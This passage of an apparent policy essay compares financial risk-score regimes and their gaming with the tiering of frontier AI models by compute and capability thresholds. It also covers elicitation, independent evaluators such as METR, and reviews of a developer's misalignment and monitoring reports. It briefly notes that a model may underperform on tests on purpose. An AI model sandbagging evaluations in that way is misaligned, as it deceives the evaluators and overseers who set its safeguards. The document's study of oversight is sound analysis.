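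The choice of boundaries also affects how alarming a product looks. Some firms told the FCA that a volatility of 12% should get a risk score of 4 or lower. They said that a fund tracking the S&P 500, which advisers often recommend to beginners, might get a 6 and put off new investors. The FCA kept its bands, arguing that even products with a reputation for safety carry risks. Statistics can show that one fund is more volatile than another, but not whether an ordinary share fund belongs in the middle of the scale or near the top.

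### Crowded classes or frequent changes

Before the SRRI came into use, its designers had to decide how wide to make its classes. Wide classes give very different funds the same score, but narrow ones make funds change class often. CESR (2009) consulted on two versions of a six-class scale, one for each side of this trade-off.

Option A was designed for stability. Its fifth class covered volatilities from 10% to 25%, so a fund at 11% would have had the same score as one at 24%. Option B split that range at 15% and used fewer, broader classes at the bottom of the scale. It spread funds more evenly, but CESR warned that more of them might change class.

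CESR had two reasons to avoid frequent changes to the score. Firms would normally update the document only about once a year, so a score that changed more often would soon be out of date. Investors might also stop trusting a score that kept changing.

CESR tested the more stable design on 544 funds from six European countries between January 2006 and December 2008. Few funds changed class, and none more than four times. Most of the changes were among the riskier classes. More funds moved in 2008, but each moved only once. CESR treated that year as something like a stress test, but it could not show what happens when a crisis drops out of the data, because the worst weeks of 2008 were still in every fund's history when the study ended.

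Many of the responding firms and associations were more worried about funds crowding into the same class. CESR (2010) explains in its feedback statement that it started from option A and added a seventh class, from 10% to 15%, to separate the riskier funds. In the final scale, CESR also moved two of the lower boundaries, from 1.6% to 2% and from 4% to 5%.

### Four weeks that change a score

The final scale still lets a fund change class without changing anything it owns. Suppose a fund has 260 weekly returns with an average of zero. In 256 ordinary weeks the typical move is 1.8%, and in four crisis weeks it is 10%. Volatility depends on the squares of these moves, so each crisis week counts for as much as 31 ordinary ones:

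√[(256 × 1.8² + 4 × 10²) / 259] × √52 ≈ 15.7%

This gives the fund an SRRI of 6. Five years after the crisis, the four bad weeks drop out of the calculation and ordinary weeks take their place. Volatility falls to about 13% and the SRRI to 5. The fund holds the same investments and could fall just as far in the next crisis, but a saver who compares the old and new documents might think the manager has made it safer.

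Where the boundaries are set determines whether the change in volatility changes the fund's score. The SRRI has a boundary at 15%, between the two volatilities, so the fund's score changed. The fund would have scored 5 both times under option A and 6 both times on the CCI scale.

A longer window makes the jump smaller but delays it. With ten years of weekly returns, the same four crisis weeks raise volatility to 14.4% instead of 15.7%, and they stay in the data for twice as long. Some firms asked the FCA for a ten-year window to match the period used for past performance. The FCA agreed, saying the longer window would better represent a product's long-term volatility.

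A fund can also cross a boundary by chance alone, because five years of returns are only a sample of the returns it could have had. CESR estimated that with three years of weekly data, the standard error of a fund's volatility is about 6% of the volatility. With five years it is a little over 4%, or about 0.6 percentage points for the 13% fund.

Those estimates assume returns follow a bell curve. If extreme weeks are as common as in Herr and colleagues' 2020 sample, where excess kurtosis averaged 23, the standard error with 260 weeks rises to more than 15% of the volatility. For the 13% fund, that is an error of about two percentage points, enough to move its measured volatility to the edge of class 6. The boundaries are therefore much more precise than the measurements firms compare with them.

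### What a fund would have to do to stay in its class

After the crisis in the example, a manager might try to prevent a change of class by selling everything and holding cash to bring volatility back below 15%. Each week in cash would replace an ordinary week with one of almost no movement, but the four crisis weeks would remain. The fund would need about 34 weeks entirely in cash to return to class 5, but the rules allow only about four months before the score has to change.

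The opposite problem arises when the crisis weeks drop out of the volatility calculation. To stay in class 6, the manager would have to make the fund more volatile, for example by borrowing or using derivatives to double its market exposure for about 29 weeks.

Ewen and Rieger simulated strategies of this kind on their ten stock indices. Each simulated fund normally put all its money in one index. It moved entirely into a risk-free investment when its volatility rose above the range for its class. If volatility fell below that range, the fund raised its exposure to 200%, which is about the legal limit for many ordinary European funds. In another version, the fund could keep doubling its exposure every four weeks until it was back in its class.

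With the 200% limit, nearly all the funds changed class. The fund that followed the MSCI World and aimed for class 7 changed class three times, and once spent 248 weeks in a row, almost five years, outside its range. Funds without the limit did better in class 7, but some needed exposures of more than 15 times their assets. Only four of the ten stayed in class 6. None stayed in class 5, because a fund can add risk quickly but a past crisis remains in its return history.

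Ewen and Rieger also warn that if many funds did this at once, they would all have a reason to sell after the same shock, which could push prices down further.

These results show how hard it would be for a fund to stay in its class, but they don't show that managers try to. The simulated funds follow a fixed rule that puts keeping their score ahead of almost everything else. Ewen and Rieger assume that managers want to avoid paperwork and losing investors who chose a certain level of risk. This is plausible when a fund's score is about to rise, but less so when it is about to fall, since few managers would borrow heavily to avoid looking safer.

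Ewen's follow-up, *Where is the Risk Reward?* (2018), estimated what investors would earn from funds run this way and compared the strategies by Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a risk-free investment divided by volatility. On the historical data, one of the class-keeping strategies had the best ratio for seven of the ten indices. Much of their success came from extra exposure when markets were rising, as in the 1990s. Few of the strategies had a significant advantage after an adjustment for the usual returns on small and cheap stocks.

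Ewen then generated 10,000 artificial 20-year price histories for each index. The strategy's average returns were about the same as those from holding the index, but its Sharpe ratios were significantly lower in every case. Trading costs, which the simulation left out, would have made the results worse. A five-year volatility measure reacts slowly, so the strategy often sells after prices have fallen and buys back after they have recovered. If managers did try to protect their scores this way, their investors would probably take on extra risk for no extra return.

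### What funds have done near rating cutoffs

No published study appears to have found European funds bunching just below the SRRI boundaries. A researcher could test for this by comparing the number of funds with a volatility of 14.5% to 15% with the number at 15% to 15.5%. If the lower group were much larger, and there were no similar gap at levels without a boundary, managers would probably be adjusting volatility to stay in the lower class. CESR acknowledged in 2009 that firms might design new funds to land in a particular class, and said that any calculation method carries this risk.

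Better evidence comes from the United States, where the research firm Morningstar rates funds from one to five stars. The rating measures past performance, adjusted for risk, and no law requires it. Morningstar ranks each fund against its peers and gives five stars to the top 10%, four to the next 22.5%, three to the middle 35%, two to the next 22.5% and one to the rest. Investors put more money into funds with more stars, so a fund just below a cutoff can gain a lot from a slightly higher return.

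*Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?* (Kim, 2020) tests whether funds near a rating cutoff try to influence their rating. Morningstar updates its ratings at the end of each month, so Kim estimated how close each fund was to a cutoff one trading day before the month ended, then looked at its return on the last day. The data covered 1990 to 2018 and included about 1.25 million monthly observations.

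Funds near a cutoff had higher returns on the last day of the month than funds farther away, and lower returns on the following day, although the evidence for the reversal was weaker. This fits a practice called portfolio pumping, in which a manager buys more of the fund's existing stocks just before the market closes. The purchases push up the closing prices, which determine the value of the whole fund. The effect was stronger for funds that hold stocks of small companies, whose prices are easier to move, and at the cutoff between four and five stars.

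Kim then used false cutoffs to test whether the pattern was a coincidence. Until June 2002, Morningstar ranked all US stock funds together, and after that it ranked them within narrower groups. When Kim swapped the two systems, measuring each fund's distance from a cutoff that didn't apply to it at the time, the effect disappeared. Kim inferred the pumping from patterns in returns and didn't observe the trades, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for funds to do better on one particular day only when they are near a real cutoff.

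Funds near cutoffs also seem to have changed how much risk they took. Evans, Kim and Maurer (2024), in *Tilting at Windmills*, studied the same change in Morningstar's system. Under the old rankings, growth funds, which buy companies with high expected growth, competed with value funds, which buy cheaper stocks and tended to get better ratings. Growth funds responded by taking more risk that broad market movements don't explain.

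Evans and colleagues used the rolling window to find funds near a cutoff. A fund is much more likely to change rating when an unusually good or bad month from three years ago is about to drop out of the calculation. Among these funds, the gap in risk between growth and value funds was 1.07 percentage points larger before the 2002 change than after it, compared with 0.78 points larger among other funds. The difference remained significant, though smaller, when the researchers compared only funds with the same style in the same month.

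The Morningstar studies show that fund managers respond to cutoffs when a better rating brings in money, but they can't show how strongly managers respond to the SRRI. More stars help nearly every fund, whereas a lower SRRI helps mainly with cautious buyers. One good day can also give a fund close to a Morningstar cutoff another star, but a single day has little effect on the SRRI, which is based on the volatility of weekly returns over five years. That makes the SRRI difficult to game with last-minute trades, so any gaming is more likely to happen when a firm designs the fund.

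### The EU's compute threshold

The best-known numerical boundary for AI is the EU AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, which Toh and Jain give as 10²⁵ training operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have exceeded the EU threshold but not the US one.

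The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two ways to count the operations. One is to multiply the number of chips, the training time, the maximum speed of each chip and the share of that speed it actually achieves. For example, 10,000 chips with a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, running at 40% of that speed, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

Alternatively, the developer can start from the model's design. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) and each token (a short piece of text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs:

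6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 10% below the threshold. But the Act also counts other work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If these add another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, the model exceeds the threshold.

A developer can keep a model's training compute below the 10²⁵ threshold in several ways. It can stop training early or use a smaller model, which probably makes the model less capable and so may also reduce the risk. It can also find more efficient training methods or let the finished model use more computation on each question, which can make the model just as capable with less training compute. Most developers would want such improvements anyway to save money, so a count just under 10²⁵ is not in itself a sign of threshold gaming, though the effect on the tier is the same whatever the motive. Toh and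 Jain recommend using compute only to raise a model's tier, never to keep a model out of a higher one.

The AI Act similarly lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. A panel of scientific experts can prompt a designation by issuing a warning. The Commission can consider the model's size, its training data, its test results, how autonomously it works and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

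The UK similarly combines a formula with judgment. Manufacturers have to raise a CCI score if it misses a serious risk, but the FCA lets them lower it in only two situations: when the product guarantees at least 90% of the investor's money, or when the score doesn't represent the overall risk. In its consultation, the FCA said a period of extreme market anomalies could make a score unrepresentative. The manager of the fund with four crisis weeks might well make that argument. Some firms objected that this discretion would tempt manufacturers to lower scores. The AI Act has less of this problem because the Commission, not the developer, decides whether to accept an exception.

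### How a capable model can stay below a capability threshold

A capability threshold should be harder to avoid than a compute threshold, because it is based on what the model can do. But the result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt, and the developer's threshold is a success rate of 50%. With one attempt per system, the model is far below the threshold. With ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 26%, and with 100 it is about 95%, well above the threshold.

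The right number of attempts to allow in a test depends on how many an attacker could realistically make. Someone trying to break into a computer can often see at once whether an attack worked, and can try again with little effort. Someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen may need weeks to discover a mistake. So 100 attempts could be realistic for a cyber test but misleading for a biological one. Tools, expert prompts and extra training can also raise a model's score, so tests that leave them out may underestimate what the model can do. Tests may also underestimate a model if it underperforms on purpose.

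The choice of test and cutoff can matter just as much. On ExploitGym, for example, a cutoff of 15% would put only Claude Mythos Preview in the higher tier, while a cutoff of 10% would also include GPT-5.5. The scores alone can't show which cutoff is right, but 10% has a practical advantage. It falls in the wide gap between GPT-5.5, at about 13%, and GPT-5.4, at about 6%, so small changes in the testing would be less likely to change a model's tier.

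When a threshold has no number, the result also depends on how testers interpret its wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) collects wording from the policies of the Forum's members, all large AI developers. Meta gave "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of a capability that could help someone make a biological weapon. A model might answer exam questions at that level but fail to work out why an experiment went wrong, so testers could disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

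Amazon's policy based its threshold on whether a model gives a "material" uplift over existing tools and public research. Suppose novices complete 30% of a task with a search engine and 45% with the model. A company that wanted to release the model could call this a modest gain of 15 percentage points, while a critic could call the same result a 50% improvement. Specifying the task, the comparison group and the size of the gain in advance would leave much less room for such disagreement.

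The Forum also separates the threshold for dangerous capabilities from the decision about whether a model's safeguards make it safe enough to release. Vague wording affects this decision too. In 2025, OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Microsoft asked whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. A company could test a model thoroughly, find that it had crossed the capability threshold, and still have wide discretion over what to do next.

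### Buffers, several indicators and unresolved doubt

One remedy is to put a buffer around the boundary. CESR considered this for the SRRI in 2009. A fund would have changed class only if its volatility was more than one standard error past the boundary. CESR put the standard error at 6% of the boundary value, so a fund in the 10% to 15% class would have moved up only above 15.9%, and a fund in the class above would have moved down only below 14.1%.

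With that buffer, the fund in the earlier example would have stayed in class 5 when the crisis raised its volatility to 15.7%. However, another fund with the same volatility could have been in class 6 because it started there. CESR chose a waiting period instead, partly because it was simpler.

An AI buffer should move models up a tier early, as Caputo and colleagues propose, and down a tier late. CESR wanted to prevent unnecessary changes to a fund's score, and showing the old score for a few more months does little harm. Delaying a dangerous model's move to a higher tier could be much worse.

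On a test with 100 independent tasks and a cutoff of 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a buffer of two standard errors would start at 40%. This accounts for ordinary luck, but it would miss the model that scored 3% with one attempt and 95% with 100. Developers would also need to estimate how much higher a model could score with more effort, for example by checking whether its score is still rising as they add attempts and tools. A buffer can't prevent gaming either, since a developer that would have aimed for 49% can aim for 39%.

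Another approach, proposed by Toh and Jain, is to rate each system on its capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The system gets the highest tier that any of these indicates. A system that can acquire resources or create other agents would move toward the top tier even if its capability scores suggested the middle one. Declaring a harmless purpose, such as education, could not lower the tier.

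Moving a model to a higher tier when any one indicator is high makes gaming harder, because a developer would have to keep every indicator low. It also produces more false alarms. Suppose a company runs five independent tests, and a harmless model has a 10% chance of failing each one. The chance that it fails at least one is 41%. If the company instead required a model to fail all five, a dangerous model with an 80% chance of failing each test would stay out of the higher tier about two times in three. Real tests overlap, so the actual figures would be less extreme, but the developer still has to choose between more false alarms and more missed dangerous models. For catastrophic harms, it makes sense to accept more false alarms, then investigate more closely to clear the harmless models.

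The remaining option is to move a model up a tier whenever the developer can't rule out that it has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra. Toh and Jain suggest a similar rule, under which a system not yet shown to be safe may go into the next tier up until its developer supplies the evidence. The EU applies the same logic when it automatically puts rarely priced products in market class 6.

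This rule does the most to discourage weak testing. If a model stays in the lower tier unless tests show that it is dangerous, a developer benefits from poor elicitation. Under this rule, the model moves up unless tests show that it is not dangerous, so poor elicitation leaves the doubt in place and the developer has to keep the stronger safeguards. But the rule's effect depends on the standard of proof for ruling out danger. A low standard lets a developer dismiss the doubt after one weak test, while an impossibly high one would put every strong model in the top tier, and the tiers would no longer help anyone decide which models need the most attention. The policy should therefore specify, before testing begins, which tests the developer must run, how much elicitation it must use and what results would keep the model in the lower tier.

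## Deciding who assigns the tier and who checks it

A policy can specify the tests and the pass mark in advance, but someone still has to run the tests and interpret the results. In finance, the firms that sell the products, outside rating companies and public bodies have all done this job.

### Four ways to assign a score

With the SRRI, the firm applies a fixed formula that outsiders can repeat, so a false score is easy to catch even though the firm has an interest in the result. But the firm publishes whatever the formula gives, even if its staff suspect the number is too low, as they might for a property fund that surveyors value once a month.

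A firm can also use its own judgment, as Standard Life did with its volatility ratings. Judgment can cover risks that a formula leaves out. But an outsider will struggle to prove that a judgment is wrong, and the firm earns more if the product looks safe.

Bond issuers usually pay an outside agency to rate them. The agency has expertise and a reputation to protect, but an issuer that dislikes a strict rating can hire another agency. Days before Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the main agencies still rated its debt at around A, well above junk. Under today's PRIIPs rules, that rating would probably have put a Lehman note in credit class 2, which has no effect on the SRI.

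Germany gave an independent office, the Produktinformationsstelle Altersvorsorge, the job of classifying its subsidized pension products. Since 2017 the office has sorted them into five classes of risk and potential return by simulating many possible paths for interest rates and share prices and calculating what a saver would receive on each. Sellers therefore don't choose the class, and the office assesses every product the same way. But an error in the office's model would affect every product, and the office still needs providers to describe accurately how their products work.

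### Raising and lowering a score in the UK

The UK's CCI score combines a formula with the manufacturer's judgment, and the rules make the score easier to raise than to lower. The manufacturer must raise it for serious risks that the formula misses, but can lower it only if the 90% guarantee applies or the score misrepresents the overall risk.

Anyone can check the guarantee by reading the contract, but whether a score misrepresents the overall risk is a matter of opinion. Firms would therefore be most tempted to lower scores here, as some of them warned the FCA. The FCA kept the exception anyway. The regime rests on the Consumer Duty, a general obligation on UK financial firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and a firm that lowered a score just to sell more would risk breaching it.

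The final rules also make it clear that the score is the manufacturer's. The FCA had proposed letting distributors, such as investment platforms, write their own product summaries, but dropped the idea after firms raised concerns about liability. A platform therefore can't change a manufacturer's 6 to a 5. If several firms manufacture a product together, they have to agree who is responsible for what. These rules help the FCA find the right firm to punish, but by then savers may have relied on the score for years.

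### Bond funds that reported safer holdings

An outside rater doesn't solve the problem if it gets its data from the firms it rates. *Don't Take Their Word for It* (Chen, Cohen and Gurun, 2021) reports a large example of this at Morningstar, the firm behind the star ratings.

Morningstar sorts bond funds into high, medium and low credit quality. It sent each fund a survey asking what percentage of its bonds had each credit rating, from AAA, the safest, down to junk bonds rated BB or lower, and turned the answers into a score. It also had lists of the bonds each fund owned, but it based the credit quality class on the survey alone.

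Chen and colleagues reclassified each fund using its actual holdings. They looked up the credit ratings of the fund's bonds and calculated the percentage held at each rating. When agencies disagreed about a bond, they followed Morningstar's method, taking the lower of two ratings or the middle one of three. They then applied Morningstar's published formula to these percentages. After they removed funds with too little data, their sample covered 675 US funds between 2003 and mid-2018. They called a fund misclassified if its holdings put it in a riskier class than the one Morningstar showed.

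Using their main method, they found that about 24.1% of funds after 2016 were classified as safer than they were. Their highest figure was 31.4%, for funds that Morningstar listed as high or medium quality in 2018. Very few funds were classified as riskier than they were.

The misclassified funds earned about 0.03 percentage points a month more than the funds Morningstar compared them with, which made their returns 16% higher. The difference disappeared when Chen and colleagues compared them with funds that held similarly risky bonds. But investors saw Morningstar's comparison. Misclassified funds received between 0.17 and 0.38 more stars, depending on the statistical controls, and charged higher fees. They were also about 12% more likely to attract more money than investors withdrew. The effect was larger for retail and retirement investors, but professional institutions also put more money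 into these funds.

The number of misclassified funds jumped after Morningstar changed its scoring in August 2010. Chen and colleagues found nine cases in 2009 and 307 in 2011, counting each fund at most once per quarter. Under the old system, each step down in credit rating added one point. The new scores were based on the chance of default, so an AA bond scored 0.56 and an unrated bond 49.44. A dollar in unrated bonds now counted as much as about 88 dollars in AA bonds.

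Some of the jump, and perhaps most of it, may have come from the change in formula. A gap between the survey and the holdings could move a fund into another class under the new scoring even if the same gap made no difference under the old one, so the jump doesn't show that funds began to misreport once honest answers put them at a greater disadvantage.

### Morningstar's reply

Morningstar blamed the discrepancies on unrated bonds, not on managers misreporting their risk. The Journalist's Resource illustrates the argument with a city that has a good credit rating and issues a bond for a new city hall. The bond has no rating, but a fund manager might report it as high quality because the city is creditworthy. A calculation from the holdings would count the bond as unrated, and Morningstar's formula gives unrated bonds the same score as bonds rated B, which is well below investment grade.

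The averages in the study partly support Morningstar. Over the whole period, unrated bonds made up 6.5% of the funds' actual holdings but only 1.7% of what they reported. No other category had nearly as large a gap. Since the formula penalizes unrated bonds heavily, a difference of a few percentage points could easily change a fund's class.

Chen and colleagues answered that their results held even when they left out every fund with any unrated bonds. This test is weaker than it sounds because it must have used a small part of the sample. More than 90% of the fund records in their full data include at least a few unrated bonds.

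Their other evidence is stronger. Unrated corporate bonds issued between 2010 and 2016 had average yields of 6.4% to 7.8%, depending on their maturity. Those yields were close to those on junk bonds and far above the 1.8% to 3.8% on bonds rated A or BBB, so investors evidently considered unrated bonds risky. The misclassified funds also did worse than their official peers in months when junk bonds fell sharply, and better when junk bonds rose. The city hall example doesn't fit the study well either, because Chen and colleagues excluded funds that specialize in municipal bonds.

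Morningstar also objected that the researchers should have compared star ratings within its official fund categories. They did so in the published version, and misclassified funds still had more stars.

Morningstar has a fair point about blame, because the study can't show what managers intended, and some of them probably believed their own ratings of unrated bonds. But the funds looked safer to investors than they were, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. Morningstar later announced that it would base the classification on its own calculations instead of the survey, because it had never been able to make sure that "everyone was following the same standards."

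### Costs that banks calculate themselves

The record on self-reported costs is more mixed. Banks that sell structured products build their costs into the price, so buyers can't see them. Before 2018, industry associations set voluntary disclosure rules, and banks used the vague wording to understate their costs. The PRIIPs rules then set an official definition. Shkel (2024) reports in *Can you trust the numbers?* that a 2023 study by Baule and colleagues, including Shkel, found that most banks' disclosed costs were by then reasonable on average.

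A reasonable average can still include many wrong figures, so Shkel looked for a way to check individual products. This is difficult because a product's cost is the difference between its price and its fair value, and estimates of fair value usually depend on a complicated model. Shkel avoided this problem by combining two products whose risks cancel out.

One pair consists of a discount certificate, which pays a share's price up to a cap, and a put warrant, which pays the amount by which the share ends below that cap. Suppose the cap is €100. If the share ends at €80, the certificate pays €80 and the warrant pays €20. If it ends at €120, the certificate pays €100 and the warrant pays nothing. Someone who buys both gets €100 either way, unless the bank fails, so the pair should cost about the same as a simple bond from that bank.

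If the bond pays out in six months and the yearly interest rate, including compensation for the risk that the bank fails, is 4%, the fair price is:

€100 × e^(−0.04 × 0.5) ≈ €98.02

If the bank charges €99.13 for the pair, the cost is about 1.13% of the fair price. That was the average cost Shkel estimated for Société Générale's pairs in December 2023. The bank's own documents implied an average cost of 0.13%.

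Only two of the eight banks, BNP and UBS, disclosed costs adequately for all the products Shkel tested. Most of the others understated costs for much of their range. Citigroup understated the cost of some products and overstated it for others, which is hard to explain as a way to attract customers. Some banks may have been slow to update their documents as prices changed, although Shkel argues that the rules don't excuse gaps this large.

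An official definition therefore seems to have improved disclosure, but it did not make the figures reliable for every product. The errors remained for years in documents anyone could download, because checking them took specialist knowledge and a clever method.

### Who decides for AI models

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, senior leaders or internal committees decide whether a model has reached a threshold, based on evidence mostly from the company's own staff. This is the second financial arrangement, in which the firm uses its judgment. These decisions are also harder to check than the bond survey was. Chen and colleagues could look up what each fund owned, but anyone repeating an AI developer's tests would need access to the model, sometimes before its release and without its safeguards.

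METR has been doing some of this checking at Anthropic by reviewing its Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February report on models automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not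 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason a model's risk is low matters as much as the rating. Strong safeguards may also work for the next model, but if the risk is low only because current models aren't capable enough to do much damage, that may not be true of the next one.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report, which included examples the company had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could have found no mistakes in its reasoning and still come away too optimistic.

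### A speed-up of 1.97

METR's next review raised a question about Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

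No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Both of Anthropic's descriptions were consistent with the estimate, but the public heard only the more reassuring one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rule that moves a model up a tier whenever the developer can't rule out a crossing would probably have moved these models up.

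Anthropic also wrote the threshold and had recently revised it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to improve a definition, but a fund manager cannot change the SRRI bands when a fund gets close to one.

Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, the evaluators explain that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

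### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners that regulators place inside banks.

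OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Access | Power over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's report | The internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic could redact any part, but made no redactions |
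| METR's team at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's team | More limited rights to publish | Terms vary |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each one | They publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

The right to redact may matter more in practice than the right to veto. Anthropic could have blocked the October review but changed none of its conclusions. In the November assessment, it could redact any non-public information, and readers did not see most of the best evidence. One useful protection is METR's right to tell readers that Anthropic has made redactions and whether the findings depend on them.

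The blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

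METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. The law lets a bank examiner return even if the bank disliked the last report, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission. Even if METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, needing that permission could create some of the same pressure that a credit rating agency feels from a paying issuer.

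Neither California nor EU law gives an outsider the final decision on whether a model has crossed one of a company's own capability thresholds. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require an independent audit. In the EU, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it itself. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to using independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions.

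### The developers' case for keeping the decision

Developers know their models best, including what went into the training, which tests went wrong and how much more a model might do with better tools. An evaluator who reads only a finished report will miss much of this, and Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. But fund managers also knew more about their unrated bonds than Morningstar did, and their reports still made the funds look too safe. Knowing more is a good reason for developers to supply and explain the evidence, but a weaker reason to let them decide what it means.

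Speed is a better argument for letting the company assign the tier. OpenAI restricted Astra as soon as it determined that the model might be Critical. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models came out on November 5, just over 16 weeks after the date it covered. If stronger safeguards had to wait for an outside decision, a dangerous model could spend months without them. But this argument applies only to moving a model to a higher tier. Waiting for approval to keep a model in a lower tier, or to move it back down, may cost the company money, but it doesn't make anyone less safe.

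Some secrecy is necessary, because a report that explained exactly how a model could help someone make a weapon would itself be dangerous. Anthropic also wants to protect commercially sensitive details, such as those about its computing power and training. These two reasons can be hard to separate, since a detail that helps a competitor build a stronger model faster may also increase the risk for everyone. How much companies need to hide seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

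But a developer can keep evidence from the public and still let outsiders judge it. Shkel proposes that banks show their pricing methods to the regulator in confidence, so that it can check their disclosed costs without revealing the methods to competitors. AI developers could do the same with test results and examples of failed monitoring, and METR's access at Anthropic shows that a company can share this kind of material with outsiders.

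Developers and evaluators could divide the work by following the UK's rule that scores go up more easily than down. The developer would assign the first tier and could raise it immediately. An independent evaluator with full access could also raise it, and the developer would need the evaluator's agreement to lower it again. The public would see the tier, any disagreement about it and a description of what the evaluator had to leave out. The evaluator would need a legal right to stay and enough qualified staff. METR has six people at Anthropic, and a public body would have to recruit from much the same small group of experts, many of whom have worked at the AI companies or have friends there.

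## Naming the tiers

Even if a developer and an outside evaluator agree on a model's tier, most people will hear only the tier's name. Similarly, few fund buyers know how a manufacturer calculated a score, but they can all read the words printed next to it. Whoever chooses those words can make a product look safer or more dangerous without changing the calculation, for example by calling a fund's 6 a "growth potential" score instead of a "risk" score.

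### From "risk score" to "risk and return score"

During the consultation on the UK's new CCI rules, respondents asked the FCA to make the "risk score" and the description beside it reflect potential returns too, so that firms could show the benefits of investing as well as the dangers. The FCA agreed and gave the score a milder name, "risk and return score", in the final rules.

The FCA said the new name would balance the message about investing and reflect the higher returns that people may earn over the long term by taking more risk. It also wants more people to invest, partly because their money helps the economy grow, and it said product information should not "inadvertently deter them from investing by overemphasising the potential risks."

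The calculation still measures only volatility, not how much a product earns. Two funds with a volatility of 13% both start with a score of 6, even if one has gained 7% a year and the other has lost 2% a year.

The new name is fair when savers compare broad types of investment. Shares have usually earned more than cash over long periods, and their prices move much more. A high number labeled only as risk could keep long-term savers in cash and leave them poorer. The EU's earlier score, the SRRI, also had both "risk" and "reward" in its name, but the later SRI dropped "reward."

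The name "risk and return" works less well near the top of the scale, where some risks bring no extra return. A manufacturer has to raise the score of a fund that concentrates its money in a few holdings. But investors can avoid that risk by spreading their money, so they have no reason to expect a reward for taking it. A product that could lose buyers more than they put in gets a 10, which a buyer could mistake for the best possible return.

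The new name probably plays down the risk of the most dangerous products. The written description could explain where higher returns might come from and when they are unlikely. But some respondents warned the FCA that the score would overshadow the description and that investors wouldn't read the description. If they are right, many people will judge the product only by a number and three or four words. The FCA cited behavioral testing in favor of the ten-point scale but cited no test of the new name.

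### When warnings put people off

The strongest support for softer wording comes from the government-commissioned Risk Warnings Review, which the Investment Association, the trade body for UK investment managers, published on April 9, 2026. Cyprus Mail's *UK investment group calls for reform of retail risk warning rules* (2026) reports that the review found people widely misunderstand the standard warning "capital at risk", which deters them from long-term investing. The review also found that firms had been reluctant to act on the growing evidence of this. It recommends that the FCA make it clearer that firms can present risks and rewards together, which would let them cut back on repetitive warnings.

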